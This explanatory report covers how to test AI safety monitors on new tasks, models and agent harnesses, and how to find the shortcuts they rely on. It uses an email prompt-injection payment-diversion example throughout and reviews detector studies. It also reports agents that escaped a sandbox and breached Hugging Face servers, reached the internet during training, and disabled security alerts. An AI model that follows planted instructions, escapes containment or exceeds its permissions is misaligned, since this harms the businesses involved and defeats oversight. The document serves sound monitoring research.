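# Testing AI safety monitors on new tasks, models and hosts, and finding which signals they depend on

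## What monitors read and what can change around them

An AI safety monitor scores an AI system's behaviour, text or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alert for a person or another program to investigate. Developers build monitors from examples such as recorded runs, simulated attacks and conversations that reviewers have labelled. They then use the monitor on unlabelled runs, which often come from a newer model doing different tasks in different software. Two kinds of experiment help to show whether it still catches misbehaviour there. A transfer test tries the monitor on a task, model or surrounding software that was not used to build it. An ablation removes one of the monitor's inputs and measures how far its performance falls.

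Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps, access to its accounts inbox. The agent opens emails, matches invoices to purchase orders and pays suppliers. One email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the next payment to a different bank account. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from material the agent reads while working, not from its user. The agent follows the instruction, and a separate program that scores the agent's log after every step raises an alert.

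The *watched model* is the language model inside the agent. The *monitor* is the program that scores the log, also called the *monitor model* if it is a language model. A *signal* is any one input to the monitor, such as the names of the tools the agent called, the watched model's written reasoning, or the number of tokens (word fragments) it produced. The *task* is the job together with the kind of misbehaviour the monitor should catch. Here the job is paying invoices and the misbehaviour is obeying a planted instruction. The *host* is the software around the watched model, including the tools, the permissions, the log format, and the harness, which gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls.

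### Three families of monitor

A **classifier on logged behaviour** takes facts from the log, such as which tools the agent called, in what order, how often and with how many errors, and learns from labelled runs which combinations go with trouble. It doesn't need to read the emails. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a fairly pure example, uses one model's recorded runs to build a finite-state machine, which maps which tool call follows which. How improbable a new run is under that machine helps predict whether the run will fail. The paper predicts failed tasks rather than misbehaviour, but the same method could also flag an agent that changes a supplier's bank details just before paying, if honest runs rarely do that. It would miss a forged payment that uses the same calls as an honest one and differs only in the account number.

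A **prompted monitor** is a language model that judges a transcript by following an instruction, without training for that job. It can read the email, the reasoning and the account number. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. After each session, the monitor reviews the tool use and reasoning of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious cases to people.

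The monitor model can also be the watched model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude replies with a compact assessment: whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look, whether Claude refused, and a sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the conversation. The researchers count it as an advantage that the assessments improve as the models do, but this also complicates testing the monitor, because changing the watched model changes the monitor model too.

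Guard models fall between these two families. They are language models that read the same text as a prompted monitor, but developers train them on labelled examples. They can therefore learn shortcuts, which are cues that separate good examples from bad ones in one dataset but aren't part of the misbehaviour.

A **probe** reads the watched model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

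score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squeezing function. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe can need much less computation than a second language model, as *GateWatch* (2026) points out. Probes can also be tiny. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9, and a probe with about 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. Both did better than prompted monitors running on far larger commercial models, though the paper calls that comparison preliminary.

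An email thread may contain thousands of tokens and the planted line only a dozen, so it matters how a probe combines them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this on prompts that sought information about biological weapons. A probe on the prompt's average activation did worse than the smallest trained classifier in the study. They attribute this to harmless text drowning out the signal in long inputs. Another version scores each token separately and keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it. The final score is the highest value the average reaches. If harmless tokens score near 0 and the planted ones 0.9, four planted tokens in a row lift the running average to 0.84, however long the email is. This version's performance fell between that of two dedicated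 classifiers that would need roughly 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the watched model. The attackers whose prompts were used in the test did not know about the probes, so the result is weak evidence about attacks designed to fool them.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) comes close to the payments case, with a probe that detects whether an agent has met an injected instruction during a multi-turn conversation. An agent that reads the white text and ignores it still counts as exposed, so a company that wants alerts only about diverted payments would need different labels.

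*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) observes that monitors reading text are easier to reuse across models but cannot see internal states, while a probe depends on how one specific version of one model represents things. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports some success in reusing probes on other models after translating the activations into shared coordinates. Families of monitors also differ in how easily a person can see what drives an alert. *GateWatch*, which monitors with readable logical rules, reports that the best ordinary probe was more accurate but had no readable rule. For most probes, then, ablation is one of the few ways to find out what the score depends on.

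Developers already run several of these monitors together. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

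OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes catch unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The same article describes a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the current monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had expanded the system because of that incident, so the replay is weak evidence about incidents of a new kind. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when a model in training found a way onto the internet and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

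### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most monitors give each run a number, the *score*, and raise an alert if it is at or above a *threshold*, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the payments monitor has scored five runs, and a reviewer has since determined which were bad.

| Run | What the agent did | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paid the account named in the white text | Bad | 0.92 |
| B | Made a large payment to a genuine new supplier | Good | 0.71 |
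| C | Forwarded a bank statement to an outsider | Bad | 0.64 |
| D | Paid a routine invoice | Good | 0.30 |
| E | Filed a receipt | Good | 0.08 |

*Recall* is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases that it flags. With the threshold at 0.60, the monitor flags A, B and C. These include both bad runs and one of the three good runs, so recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 leaves only A, a bad run, so the false-positive rate falls to 0% but recall drops to 50%.

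AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random bad example scores above a random good one, with a tie counting as half. It measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. Suppose runs A and C are bad and runs B, D and E are good, which makes six pairs of one bad run and one good run. If A scores above all three good runs and C scores above D and E but below B, five of the six pairs are ranked correctly. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

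A monitor can stop flagging runs even when its AUROC doesn't change. If a new log format halved every score, the five runs would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the highest score would fall to 0.46, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.60 would flag nothing.

AUROC also gives weight to false-positive rates that no company would accept. If the agent handles 10,000 good runs a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 100 false alerts a day. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare bad runs are. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates. They use a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically so that lower rates carry more weight.

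These figures are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues report that, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another monitor, so they do not reveal misuse that both monitors miss.

### Task, watched model and host

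Each part of the payments case can change after the company has built its monitor.

The **task** changes when the agent gets a new job, such as payroll, or when the job stays the same but the type of misbehaviour changes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for failures that include getting around restrictions, misleading users, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Some failures are hard to foresee. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. A monitor that has learned only to recognise planted instructions can't be expected to catch that.

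The **watched model** changes with each new release, and also between releases when operators fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or compress it to make it cheaper to run. Duan found that fine-tuning in particular often degrades a probe that hasn't been retrained.

The **host** has the most parts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the harness into a component that decides what enters the model's context, an interface that turns the model's output into actions, and a layer of checks that includes permissions and audit records. A change to any of them can alter what a monitor reads. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness description must record, including the enabled tools and their exact formats, the permission rules and the time limits. Its worked example is a hypothetical set-up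 of the coding agent Claude Code, with permission modes that range from planning only to bypassing permission checks. The log of the same model doing the same job could contain many approval requests in one mode and none in another.

Researchers have begun to vary the host deliberately. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, runs its scenarios on four production harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw) that differ in their interfaces, how they coordinate tools and what they retain between sessions. A host can also change without a new release. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studies harnesses that update themselves and traces the effects through their memory, their prompts and skills, and their tools.

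"Host" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) uses "host system" for the machine that a sandbox protects from the agent. In work on probes, "host model" would mean the model whose activations the probe reads. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "base model", and this report calls it the watched model. The meaning of "harness" is hardly more settled. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) finds the word used for both a suite of tests and the software that controls a running agent.

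The closest parallel to "host" as used here is in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It describes the host as the process that coordinates the model, controls connections and enforces permissions and consent. The protocol puts tools in separate servers, whereas here they count as part of the host. Under the protocol, the host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only what it needs. A monitor attached to the payments server might therefore see the transfer but not the email that prompted it.

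One upgrade can change the task, the watched model and the host together. Suppose the company moves to the next version of its vendor's agent, which runs a newer model. The new harness replaces six payment tools with one that runs short scripts, and it logs a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The finance team is pleased with the upgrade and has the agent handle expense refunds too, where the likely misbehaviour is approving claims without receipts.

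The log classifier looks for tool names that no longer appear. The prompted monitor still works, but it has less to read, and its instructions are about invoices. The probe will not run if the new model's activation vector has a different length, because the probe's weights will not fit it. If recall falls from 90% to 50%, the company cannot tell from the drop alone which change caused it. To find out, it would have to vary the task, the model and the host one at a time.

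## Why performance in new settings is the stronger test

Developers usually test a monitor by training it on most of their labelled runs and having it score the rest. In this in-distribution test, the test runs are new but come from the same tasks, models and software as the training runs. A good result shows that the monitor has learned a rule that works in those settings. Usually several rules would work, and the result doesn't show which one the monitor learned.

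Suppose the company in the payments example trains its monitor on 500 ordinary runs and 500 attacks staged by its security team. To stage an attack, the team adds a fake supplier to the database, plants the white text and lets the agent run. Every attack has two features that no ordinary run has. The agent paid an account that appeared only in an email, and the supplier's record was less than a day old. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly using either feature, and it can't tell from the training data that the first is a sign of fraud while the second only reflects how the team staged the attacks.

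To tell the rules apart, the company needs a setting where the habit is missing or reversed. Payroll has no suppliers, so the new-supplier rule gives every run there the same score. At a newly opened subsidiary, every honest payment goes to a new supplier, while a fraudster might pose as one that the parent company has used for years. Setting aside 200 of the original runs for testing wouldn't help, and neither would making another 10,000 the same way, because the staged attacks would all show the same habit.

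| Rule the monitor learned | AUROC on fresh source runs | AUROC on payroll | AUROC at the new subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account appears only in an email | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The supplier's record is new | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Reversals like this also occur in real data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports that attacked runs have shorter tool outputs than normal runs in one agent benchmark and slightly longer outputs in another.

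Suppose the company thinks the monitor is equally likely to have learned either rule. A monitor using either one would pass the in-distribution test, so a pass leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Payroll is a new setting where other things might go wrong, so suppose a monitor using the account rule has an 80% chance of passing there and one using the new-supplier rule has a 10% chance. A pass on payroll then raises the odds that the monitor learned the account rule to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. A failure lowers them to 2 to 9, or 18%. The transfer test is stronger because the two rules are likely to produce different results, but it loses that advantage if the new setting contains the same shortcut.

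### How much familiar data flatters a monitor

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) splits one dataset in two ways. The data covers 80 agent tasks, such as managing files and searching databases, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the tools' inputs, outputs, or both. The random split can put sessions of the same task in both the training and test data, while the task-disjoint split keeps all sessions of a task in one or the other.

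| What the detector reads | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| The content of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

The attacks mostly changed the content of the tool calls rather than the choice of tools, so tool names and lengths held little evidence of an attack. Zavrak concludes that the detector in the top row had learned which tools go with which task. Recognizing the task would help if attacks were more common in some tasks than in others, or if the same altered argument turned up in several sessions of one task. With a random split, both patterns would appear in the training and test data. The 25.8-point difference is a rough figure, because the task-disjoint score had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs and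 the test set held only 16 of the 80 tasks.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trains linear probes to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every test part contains prompts from datasets that are also in training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead holds out each dataset in turn and trains on the rest. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets held out. This means that the share of pairs in which the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, about 22 times as many. Across four monitored models, cross-validation overstated the pooled score by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

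Six of these datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from. This is easy to do, since a classifier using the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time. But the single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin still found an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

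Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and the experiments give good reason for caution. To look for them, the study used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large set of more interpretable features. It then retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and computed, for each feature *j*,

retention = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets *i*, of (weight of *j* without dataset *i*) ÷ (weight of *j* with every dataset)

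A feature has a retention near 1 if it matters equally whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset from the raw activations slightly worsened overall performance on held-out datasets, though one dataset gained 21 points and another lost 34. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack.

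A drop in accuracy on new data can also have other causes. The held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the others lack, or it may just be hard. Training the same kind of monitor on the target dataset, as a within-target control, helps to check for difficulty. In Fomin's collection, the probe was right on 77.7% of the prompts in the deepset dataset when the whole dataset was held out, and on only 80.2% when other deepset prompts were in the training data, so the low score seems to reflect difficulty more than poor transfer. On another dataset, jayavibhav, holding out the whole dataset lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1%, which difficulty alone can't explain. Whatever the cause, a company that had relied on the cross-validated figure would have overestimated the monitor's accuracy on new data.

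### When familiar data makes a monitor look worse

The error can also go in the opposite direction. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated runs of coding agents. Language models wrote the runs from templates based on security incidents, and in some runs the agent turns to unauthorised actions such as copying secrets or installing a back door. One monitor is a rule-based guard that matches each step against 847 text patterns, and another is GPT-4.1-mini prompted to act as a monitor. The paired set has 639 bad runs and 639 clean ones on the same tasks. A held-out set has 108 of each, written from incident templates that nobody used when developing the patterns.

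| Monitor | False-positive rate, paired set | False-positive rate, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based guard | 18.6% | 77.8% |
| Prompted monitor | 36.4% | 5.6% |

A company choosing the monitor with fewer false alarms on the paired set would have picked the rule-based guard, which flagged about half as many clean runs as the other monitor. On the held-out set, the rule-based guard flagged 14 times as many (84 of 108 clean runs, compared with 6). The held-out set is small, but this difference is too large to attribute to chance.

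Felicia and colleagues attribute the switch to the templates behind the patterns. The clean runs in the paired set came from those same templates, which they say made the runs artificially easy for the rules and artificially hard for the prompted monitor. The claim about the rules is convincing, since people who write patterns while looking at certain harmless runs will tend to avoid flagging them. It is less clear why the same runs should be hard for a language model. The prompted monitor's recall also rose, from about 62% to 95%, so the held-out runs may have been easier for it. If so, its 5.6% may not hold in the next setting either.

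The same benchmark includes a leave-one-category-out test over six kinds of violation. It measures the early-intervention rate, the share of detected bad runs where the alert came at the first bad step or within three steps after it. Felicia and colleagues removed all examples of one category from the prompted monitor's instructions and tested it on that category. The rate averaged 0.02 below the monitor's overall 0.59, and the largest drop was 0.04, for attacks on the software supply chain. The rule-based guard averaged 0.07 below its overall 0.26, and its largest drop was 0.14.

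That is encouraging for the prompted monitor, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Felicia and colleagues compare each category with the average over all categories, and it would be more useful to compare it with the same category before they removed its examples. A category that was always harder than average would show a drop even if removing its examples had no effect. The guard has no training phase, so no examples could be withheld from it, and its figures show only that its patterns suit some categories better than others.

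### When in-distribution scores are a good guide

There is a serious case for the easier test, on familiar data, because its results can predict performance in new settings. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. The shifts included satellite photographs from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. After they rescaled the axes to spread out values near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. For satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and hardly ever off it.

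Accuracy was still lower on the shifted data, so even here in-distribution scores predict which model will do best after the shift, but not how well it will do. If monitors behaved this way, a company could choose between candidates on familiar data, then run one transfer test on the winner to measure its performance in the new setting.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the model must spot tumours. The test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

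Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random seed and the number of passes over the data. They also used a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. Among classifiers built on the same network, accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one rose together up to a point. Beyond it, classifiers that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. This trade-off disappeared from the plot when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained longest, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets.

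In their explanation, the relation between the two accuracies depends on what the shift does to the cues. If the shift is mild and the useful cues still work, the two accuracies rise together. If several cues work equally well on the source but only some still work on the target, models with the same source score get different target scores, as the two rules in the payments example do. If a cue that helps on the source misleads on the target, the relation can turn negative. Suppose the account rule makes occasional mistakes on the staged attacks and scores 0.97, while the new-supplier rule scores 1.0. Picking the monitor with the best in-distribution score would then select the new-supplier rule, which is the shortcut.

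*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels, combined with irrelevant or shortcut features, can be enough to reverse the usual pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on new data. This matters for monitors because reviewers often disagree about whether an agent misbehaved.

The monitoring studies differ on whether rankings from familiar data hold in new settings. In Zavrak's data, the detector that read content did best under both splits, so the random split ranked the detectors correctly even though it misestimated their performance. Fomin's probes on four watched models all scored above 0.99 in cross-validation but between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets, so the cross-validation scores were almost no help in ranking them. The two StepShield monitors switched order on false positives. None of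 these comparisons covers enough monitors to fit a trend line, and the large studies that do are about images. Until someone runs such a study on monitors, a developer has little reason to assume that the best monitor on familiar data will also be the best elsewhere.

### What a transfer test cannot prove

Two datasets can share a shortcut. If the company's security team also stages the payroll attacks and always works after office hours, a monitor that has learned to rely on the time of day will still pass. Fomin warns that holding out a dataset understates the problem when the remaining datasets were made by similar methods, and recommends choosing datasets that differ in format and kind of attack. Zavrak's task-disjoint test may have this weakness, because all its attacked sessions come from one watched model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions come from eight. A check on tool names,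 lengths and fingerprints found no trace of which model had produced a session, but the content detector could still have picked up GLM-4-Flash's writing style. If it did, even 0.891 is too high, because that style is a clue to attacks in every task in the test.

Labels can also change meaning between datasets. One dataset may count every run with a planted instruction as bad, while another counts only the runs in which the agent obeyed it. Suppose a monitor scores every run with a planted instruction 1 and every other run 0, and its test set has 100 clean runs and 100 with a planted instruction, of which the agent obeyed 30. If only those 30 count as bad, the monitor's AUROC is 0.79 and its false-positive rate is 41%, although it did what its developers trained it to do. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines a related problem within a single evaluation, which is how a fully reproducible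 study of agent security can report an outcome that its own treatment label partly defines.

A transfer test also does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. Fomin's held-out datasets are fixed collections of prompts, and nobody wrote them to get past these particular probes.

Finally, success on one target doesn't reliably predict success on the next. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports leave-one-dataset-out results for probes on malicious prompts, using the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison each time. On a Llama model, the AUROC was 0.98 for one held-out dataset and 0.80 for another. Adding a short text that asks the model to reflect raised the AUROC on deepset from 0.80 to 0.89 but lowered it on mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, from 0.83 to 0.63. Changing the watched model can matter even more. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs.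 In Fomin's tests, probes trained without any InjecAgent examples caught 98.9% of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B.

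## Building the held-out splits

To find out which part of the upgrade hurt the monitor, the company in the payments example has to vary the task, model and host separately. It also has to plan the tests before training the monitor, because a run used for training can't later count as new.

### Laying out the cells

The first step is to list the levels of each factor. Suppose the company has runs of four tasks (invoices, refunds, supplier registration and payroll), three watched models (A, B and C) and two hosts (the old harness and the new one). Each combination is a cell, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells. The company holds out payroll, model C and the new host, and trains the monitor on the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 cells that contain none of them. The other 18 are test cells.

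| What is new | Test cells | What the score helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2 | The effect of payroll, with familiar models and the old host |
| Model only | 3 | The effect of model C, on each familiar task |
| Host only | 6 | The effect of the new host, on each familiar task and model |
| Task and model | 1 | Whether payroll and model C together do more harm than their separate effects suggest |
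| Task and host | 2 | The same for payroll and the new host |
| Model and host | 3 | The same for model C and the new host |
| All three | 1 | How the monitor does after the whole upgrade |

The company also keeps back some runs from the six training cells as an in-distribution test. Suppose the monitor's AUROC is 0.95 on those runs, and averages 0.92 when only the task is new, 0.93 when only the model is new and 0.85 when only the host is new. Subtracting the three drops (0.03, 0.02 and 0.10) from 0.95 predicts about 0.80 when all three are new. If the monitor scores 0.62 there, some combination of changes is lowering AUROC more than the separate drops predict, and the cells with two changes help to identify it. Suppose those cells match their predictions except for payroll on the new host, which scores 0.65 instead of about 0.82. A plausible cause is that the new host logs only a summary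 of the model's reasoning, and payroll fraud shows up mainly in the reasoning. AUROC drops don't add exactly, particularly near 0.5 and 1.0, so the prediction is only a guide to where to look.

If the company had tested only the last cell, it would have had a score of 0.62 and nothing to compare it with. Abbasi and colleagues were in this position when they trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded runs from five commercial models. All five detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. But the two benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools, how the attacks were made, where the runs came from and what counts as a successful attack. The researchers say they can't tell from their evidence which difference caused the failure, and they call for pairs of benchmarks that differ in only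 one factor.

The 24-cell design also has limits. Only one host appears in training, so the monitor can't learn which parts of a log stay the same from host to host. Results on one held-out task are also weak evidence about new tasks in general. The company can repeat the experiment with a different task, model and host held out. There are 24 ways to choose them, and each cell is the all-new cell in exactly one. Retraining 24 times takes little compute for a linear probe but a lot for a fine-tuned guard model.

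Some cells may also be impossible to fill, for example if model C doesn't run on the old host. The company then has no runs in which only the model is new, so it can't separate the effect of model C from the effect of the new host.

Each cell needs both good and bad runs. In the AgentDojo data that Abbasi and colleagues used, GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the successful attacks, so a monitor could do well partly by recognising GPT-4o. To check for this, they reweighted the attacks to match the mix of models in the normal runs. The detector for which they report the result still scored only 0.486.

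### Choosing what must not straddle the split

Runs in different cells can be near-copies of each other. If the security team wrote one attack email and used it on both invoices and refunds, holding out refunds puts the same email on both sides of the split. The company therefore has to choose a grouping unit, meaning something that runs have in common, and keep all runs that share it on the same side. The unit could be a task template, a user's request, an attacker's goal, a model family or a set of tools.

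Which unit to split by depends on the claim the company wants to make. The AgentDojo runs cover 117 user tasks but only 30 attacker goals. Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested detectors within AgentDojo, first splitting the runs so that no user task appeared in both the training and test data. The three detectors that read only tool names, counts and lengths scored between 0.741 and 0.840. When the researchers split the attacks by attacker goal instead, the same detectors scored between 0.645 and 0.719. Much of what the detectors learned under the first split seems to have been specific to particular goals, which appeared in both the training and test data. A company that expects new attacks on familiar tasks should give more weight to the lower scores.

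The company can also require both the user task and the goal to be new. If it holds out a fifth of the user tasks and a fifth of the goals, and every goal appears equally often with every task, 64% of the attacked runs are available for training and 4% have both a new task and a new goal. The remaining 32% have only one of the two. These runs should stay out of training, but the company can report them separately, as it does with the single-change cells.

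A shared unit doesn't always inflate the score. Every AgentDrift run has an invented setting, with a user, a company, contacts and a date. In the benchmark's released split, 99.3% of test runs have a setting that also occurs in training. But when Abbasi and colleagues made five new splits with no shared settings, none of the 25 comparisons showed a drop in AUROC distinguishable from zero. Holding out tasks made no clear difference either, unlike in Zavrak's data. This is likely in part because all the tasks in an AgentDrift domain, such as banking or email, use the same tools, so an unseen task still has familiar tools. Holding out a whole domain also holds out all its tools, so a drop could come from the new domain or the new tools.

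The split also needs to account for model families. If model C is a fine-tuned copy of model A, training the monitor on A and holding out C tests it on a modest update. A claim about models from other developers needs a split that puts all models from the same family on the same side.

### Fixing the monitor and the plan

Before anyone scores the target, the company should finalize the monitor's features or prompt, its threshold, the rules for cleaning and labelling the data, and the analysis. The threshold has to come from source runs, because choosing it on the target would use the labels the monitor is tested against. The other choices can change the result just as much.

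Abbasi and colleagues dropped AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 38% of the normal runs (236) but only 3% of the successful attacks (70). Attack runs and normal runs also differ in length, so this changed how hard the normal runs were to tell apart from attacks. The rule for labelling failed attacks had a larger effect. The AgentDrift-trained detector that combines tool counts with other behavioural features scored 0.473 when failed attacks were left out of the test and 0.626 when they were counted as good runs. The result was higher in the second case because the detector gave failed attacks lower scores than normal runs. A developer who saw both results before choosing a rule could easily justify the one that gave the higher result.

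The plan should also state what would count as success and failure. Before running one of their monitors, Abbasi and colleagues registered the hash of their plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the plan. They had predicted that the monitor would flag fewer failed attacks than a particular classifier, but the classifier flagged none, so no monitor could have flagged fewer. They replaced the comparison through a dated amendment. Rehearsing the whole analysis on source data may catch some problems of this kind.

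They also disclose that they completed the plan for testing AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo after they knew the results, so its rule for what counts as "near chance" deserves less weight than the monitor's registered predictions. This hardly matters here, since scores of 0.47 to 0.52 are near chance under any sensible rule.

### The within-target control and the transfer gap

If the monitor scores 0.52 on payroll, the transfer score alone can't show why. The monitor may have learned something on the other tasks that doesn't apply to payroll, or payroll fraud may leave no trace in the signals it uses. In the second case, a monitor of this kind would fail on payroll however it was trained.

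A within-target control can help to. The company trains the same kind of monitor on some payroll runs, tests it on others, and computes

transfer gap = control's score − transferred monitor's score, on the same target examples

If the control scores 0.90, the gap is 0.38. The signals can separate good payroll runs from bad ones, but the original monitor didn't learn how. If the control scores 0.55, the gap is only 0.03, but that doesn't mean the monitor works well. The features may be too weak, the labels too noisy or the payroll examples too few, and collecting more varied source data probably won't help until the company knows which problem it has.

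The five detectors that failed on AgentDojo looked alike until Abbasi and colleagues added this control, training each kind on other AgentDojo tasks.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained within AgentDojo | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features such as run length | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus counts of each tool | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
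| The same features, plus the sequence of tools | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| A numerical summary of each step's text | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Word frequencies | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

They decided in advance that a control needed an AUROC of at least 0.80, among other conditions, before they would blame transfer. The bottom three detectors met that threshold. The behavioural detector didn't, so they describe its features as weak on the target. The detector with tool counts missed by 0.003, and they call its result mixed. A company with the same scores would do well to report the gap and its uncertainty, and to put little weight on whether a control falls above or below 0.80.

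The control can also score higher than it should. The word-frequency detector scored 0.996 within AgentDojo, but five fixed strings of attack text appear in 99.6% of the successful attacks there and in none of the normal runs. A rule that only looks for those strings scores 0.998. The control may have learned to rely on them, in which case its gap of 0.48 partly reflects that the transferred detector hadn't learned them. So a large gap isn't always evidence that the monitor missed something about misbehaviour.

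### Baselines

Simple baselines help to show how much of a score the monitor has earned.

A **word-count classifier** learns which words are more common in bad runs. It usually gives less weight to words that appear in most runs, and it does not model what the agent did. On AgentDrift, this classifier scored 0.999. Its strongest indicator of a harmless run was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the normal training runs and 5% of the attacked ones because the model that wrote the data had used a different template for each category. Removing the digits hardly changed the score, since many other words also differed between the templates. When a word-count classifier does this well, a high score from a more sophisticated monitor on the same data is weak evidence that the monitor recognises attacks.

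A **length-only score**, which ranks runs by how long they are, reached 0.675 on AgentDojo. That makes the behavioural detector's 0.74 in the control look less impressive.

Comparing the trained detectors with an **untrained prompted monitor** shows whether training on the source helped. Abbasi and colleagues used Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt, which has a language model judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs where all five trained detectors were near chance, so a monitor could do well on those runs without training on them.

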